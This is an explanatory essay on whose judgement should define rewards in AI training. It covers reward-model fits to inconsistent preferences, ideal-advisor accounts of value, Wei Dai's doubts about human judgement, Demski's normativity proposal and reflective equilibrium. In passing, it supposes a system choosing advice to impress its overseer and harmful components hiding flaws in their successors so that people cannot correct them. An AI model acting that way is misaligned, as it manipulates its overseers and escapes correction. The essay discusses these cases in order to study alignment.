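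A reward model has to give each design a single score. If she compares every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three designs the same score, even though she has definite opinions about them. If she compares A with B and B with C 100 times each, but C with A only 50 times, the best fit scores A about 0.53 points above B, and B about 0.53 above C. The reward model then gives A a 74% chance of beating C, although she chose C every time. That ranking results from how often the developers showed her each pair.

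The poor fit can alert developers to the conflict, but it doesn't show them which preference to drop. Someone who takes present judgement as the standard can't call any of the three a mistake. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a woman whose preferences among holidays in New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles form the same kind of loop. If she pays $10 each time to swap a ticket for one she likes better, three swaps return her to the ticket she started with and leave her $30 poorer. Most people who noticed themselves doing this would want to change one of their preferences, so they evidently think their present preferences are open to correction.

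### If the standard is what someone would judge after reflection

Many philosophers have therefore defined a person's good as what she would want under better conditions. Rosati (1995) calls the modern versions "Ideal Advisor" accounts, and says that Henry Sidgwick suggested them and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed them. Loeb (1995) explains that, for Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive as much criticism by facts and logic as possible, a process Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who is offered a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask whether he would prefer the new job after such therapy.

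Railton's 1986 paper "Moral Realism" gives a more careful version. It compares a person, A, with an idealised version of her, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's mind, body, history and circumstances. A's good is what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were in A's actual situation. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton chose this form to avoid a mistake in simpler definitions, which define a person's good as what her ideal self would want for herself. A+ knows the way home and would not want a map for herself, but she would want A, who is lost, to look for one.

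The definition still needs limits. Rosati notes that a fully informed person would want herself to want some things that are not part of her own good. For example, she might want herself to give a kidney to a stranger. Developers who use this definition therefore have to decide whether a system should serve what a person would endorse if fully informed or what would benefit her.

On this view, a reward is wrong if it follows a judgement that the person would withdraw after reflection. Ratings alone don't show which judgements those are, so training on approval can reveal the error only if someone gives the person more information and time and then asks again. Approval-directed agents include a modest amount of this reflection, because they act on the rating an overseer would give after thinking at length.

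Carlsmith gives several cases where someone's present attitudes seem mistaken. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would reject her passion if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Alfred only needs to learn what the puppy is to correct his mistake. For Betty and Harriet, someone also has to decide which of their attitudes should overrule the others, and more information may not settle that.

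### How long to think, and about what

In *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano warns that thinking for a very long time might change his priorities. He might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He suggests asking instead what the overseer would say after a few hours at a desk under completely normal conditions.

A few hours of reflection would be enough for the overseer to notice the loop among the transit designs, but probably not to overturn a prejudice that everyone around her shares. That might take years of argument and new experience. A shorter period of reflection is less likely to change her values for the worse, but it also corrects fewer of her mistakes.

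Carlsmith imagines an extreme case, a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something the present Carlsmith has no concept for, and insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He may have seen something precious, or his values may have become alien to the human he once was, and his confidence is no evidence either way.

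The difficulty also arises with ordinary experiences. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or errors of logic but turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If ideal reflection includes reading the novel, she really values egoism, but excluding it protects her present values from a possible correction.

Idealising a person's values requires choosing which kind of reflection counts, and Carlsmith finds problems with every way of choosing. Requiring full information, whatever the person thinks of it, leads to galaxy Joe. If her present attitudes choose the procedure, her present judgement is again the final standard. If her idealised attitudes choose it, someone must already have chosen how to idealise them. Carlsmith concludes that people's hypothetical selves have only the authority that people decide to give them. On this view,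 reflection can show a person that she is mistaken by standards she already accepts, but the choice of standards remains partly a decision.

### Judgement in unfamiliar conditions

Wei Dai, who has several posts on AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page, doubts that human judgement is safe to begin with. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different, since people also acquired them from a limited range of cases. He suspects that people judge sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations.

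In one of his examples, a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to have feelings. The player must decide whether she may switch the game off, and whether it matters if she saves the creatures first but never plans to restart them, or if identical copies are running elsewhere. Leaving the game on could also be wrong, because it might waste resources that could do more good. Few people would trust their intuitions about such cases, and advanced AI could make these cases much more common.

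A commenter thought Dai had the danger backwards, because gut feeling is what stops someone whose grand theory of society implies killing a whole class of people. Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience too, and later concluded that intuition and explicit reasoning should check each other. Rohin Shah pointed out that people can often use explicit reasoning to recognise that they are in a strange situation. Dai agreed that this helps, but thought it would fail under enough pressure. A persuasive bad argument can defeat explicit reasoning, and both checks fail when people reason towards what they already want to believe.

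Dai's proposed remedy is itself a form of idealisation. An AI could ultimately answer to simulated people in a safe, familiar environment where nobody can manipulate them. In the meantime it would learn from actual people, and could stop relying on them if they became corrupted. Shah objected that people in a situation may judge it better than people imagining it from a distance. Christiano answered that the simulated people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views, and Shah accepted this. But the simulated people would then have to tell improving experiences from corrupting ones in advance, the same difficulty as with the novel.

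### If values are facts that no judgement creates

Some philosophers think that even ideal reflection only discovers what is valuable. In *Facts and Values*, Railton (2003) proposes to "harden up values" rather than soften facts. His account partly fits this view. As Zhuang (2025) describes it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, a person's good consists of natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinions. But those facts still concern what some version of the person would want. Stronger forms of realism hold that something could be good or bad regardless of what anyone would want under any conditions.

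The philosopher Sharon Street argues against this stronger view. Another community could have used the word "good" for a different property, and she sees no standard independent of both communities' attitudes for judging whose use is better. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) reports Timothy Williamson's reply that both communities could still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. They would be talking about different things, as two people are when one uses "bank" for a lender and the other for the side of a river. His reply defends the existence of such truths, but a developer can't use it to decide which of them a system should act on.

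If values are independent facts, a reward can be wrong even if everyone would approve of it after unlimited reflection. Training on approval could never reveal an error that all the judges share and can't correct by reasoning. Peter Singer gives a reason to expect such errors. Many people object more strongly to pushing someone off a bridge to save five others than to diverting a trolley with the same result. Singer attributes this difference to emotions that evolved when people could kill only at close range, and thinks the difference has no moral importance.

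In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad separate the technical problem of making AI systems act on a chosen set of values from the normative problem of choosing those values. They note that technical proposals often presuppose human preferences as the answer to the normative problem. But people who reject that answer can't avoid human judgement either. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification must appeal to judgement in some way. Someone who thinks values are independent of what people think, and someone who thinks they are whatever people would endorse after ideal reflection, would therefore ask people much the same questions, but would disagree about whether a fully considered answer could still be false.

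### When a later judgement should change earlier rewards

Suppose an overseer trains a system that advises seriously ill patients. In 300 comparisons, she prefers the answer that recommends the treatment that would keep the patient alive longest. Then the system drafts two answers for a woman of 90 who would spend the extra months gained from treatment in hospital, away from her husband. The overseer prefers the answer that advises against treatment. She realises that she had been using length of life as a stand-in for something else, and that she would now reverse 120 of her earlier choices.

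If a reward model uses only whether an answer recommends the longest life, it fits the 301 comparisons by giving such answers a 300/301, or 99.7%, chance of winning, so her discovery has almost no effect. If she corrects the 120 earlier labels, the figure falls to 180/301, or 60%, and a model that also uses patients' circumstances can learn when she prefers such answers and when she doesn't. But the system has already trained on the old rewards. To undo this, developers would have to retrain an earlier version of it, which is expensive for a large model and possible only if they kept that version and the comparisons.

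The new judgement could also be the mistaken one. She may have found one case unusually moving, or the system may have described it in a way that swayed her. We can't tell which to believe by counting 300 judgements against one, or by always trusting the latest. Since the system can't separate a person's goals from her errors using her behaviour alone, it needs some way to decide which judgements to trust, and that method may be wrong too.

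### Learning when no feedback is final

Abram Demski's series of posts *Pointing at Normativity* looks for a way to learn under these conditions. He uses *normativity* to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people convey with the word "should". His main example is language. Children hear plenty of mistakes, no grammar book contains all the rules, and even fluent speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence. Each of these sources gives evidence about correct usage but none defines it, and nearly everyone still learns to speak. A model trained only to predict text would learn the mistakes along with everything else.

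Demski wants a system to treat human feedback in the same way, at every level. The overseer in the medical example might give three kinds of feedback:

- "This answer is better than that one."
- "Give less weight to the ratings I made when I saw only the survival figures."
- "I'm too quick to disown old ratings after an upsetting case, so allow for that."

A person training an AI system can comment on her own ratings, then comment on those comments, and so on. Each comment tells the system how to learn from the feedback before it. If the last comment were final, any error in it would be permanent, so Demski wants every level to remain open to correction. Because nobody can give feedback at infinitely many levels, the system has to apply what it learns at one level to the others. For example, evidence that strong emotion distorts her ratings should also make the system cautious about her comments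 on those ratings.

He adds that people should be able to correct how a system reached its answer. The overseer may find nothing wrong with a piece of advice but object that the system chose it by working out what would impress her. She can point to examples of manipulation even if she can't define it. The system then has to generalise from those examples, because she can't inspect every line of reasoning.

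A system can treat ratings as uncertain evidence and still use a fixed method to interpret them. In Demski's proposal, people can correct the method as well. He objects to HCH, Christiano's ideal of a person consulting copies of herself, because people who noticed a systematic flaw in its reasoning would have no systematic way to fix it. A commenter thought such a fix might be possible if everyone in the tree of copies had enough time and the tree were deep enough.

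Demski's first design uses *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the top few per cent of a set of mostly safe options because their ranking of those options may be wrong. If one option in a million is catastrophic and a quantilizer picks from the top 1%, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in 10,000, even if every catastrophic option ranks at the top. In the full design, quantilizers also choose the rankings, options and percentages that other quantilizers use, until a further round would change nothing.

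Demski found two serious faults in it. The system can't later reinterpret the changes that each piece of feedback makes to it, which defeats much of the purpose. Harmful components could also select subtly flawed successors and then disappear, leaving nothing for people to correct.

Jérémy reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, and judged that it describes the endless series of levels well but doesn't solve it. A system that examines itself depends heavily on its starting assumptions, and two such systems might reach different conclusions. The reviewers also questioned the comparison with language, since no single usage is correct for both journalism and fiction. Shah doubted that people can give good feedback at high levels, where they often miss points that would be obvious in a particular case. He thought a system with a reasonable idea of what it means to be helpful might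 be good enough.

### A vicious circle or ordinary inquiry

Correcting judgements with other judgements looks circular, and philosophers have faced the same objection about logic. In 1955, Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of logic by the particular inferences they accept, and justify inferences by the rules. The encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes his admission that "this looks flagrantly circular". He considered the circle harmless because people can revise either one. They amend a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't give up.

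Rawls applied this method to ethics and called its goal *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which someone's principles and judgements agree after each has corrected the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that he started from considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. This standard would rule out many ratings by tired or hurried workers. Even considered judgements are open to revision. In the usual version of the method, people must also consider rival principles and relevant findings from fields such as psychology.

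The philosopher Norman Daniels added a condition that helps separate inquiry from a vicious circle. A background theory supports a principle only if the theory has some support besides the judgements that already favoured the principle. For example, if developers claim that calm raters judge values better, they can't support the claim by showing that calm raters agree with a reward model trained on calm raters. The claim would have some independent support if calm raters did better on factual questions with known answers, although people who judge facts well may still judge values badly.

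Critics reply that a set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still be false. Someone who starts with a firm commitment to killing at random could, in principle, adjust all their other beliefs to fit it. People may also reach different conclusions depending on where they start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment in which the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders answer that people can learn about such effects and allow for them, but this reply works only if people actually do so.

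Researchers could test whether the order in which people hear arguments affects the views they end up endorsing, using questions that have no agreed answer. They would record people's first judgements, then randomly assign them to two groups that get the same facts and the best arguments on each side, but in different orders. Later they would show people their own inconsistencies and let them revise any judgement and their reasons for it. They would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 60% of one group and 50% of the other endorsed a view. They could also ask people beforehand which influences would count as corrections, so that nobody could approve of an influence only after it had changed their mind.

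It would be progress if the two groups moved closer together and their revised judgements stayed the same months later. The evidence would be stronger if those judgements also predicted what people decided about new cases, because a person can make old ratings consistent just by changing the inconvenient ones. If people's final judgements still depended on the order of the arguments, developers could let a system rely on the judgements that were the same in either order and have it ask about the rest. Even complete agreement would not show whether people had discovered a fact about value or shared a bias that no argument in the experiment could change.
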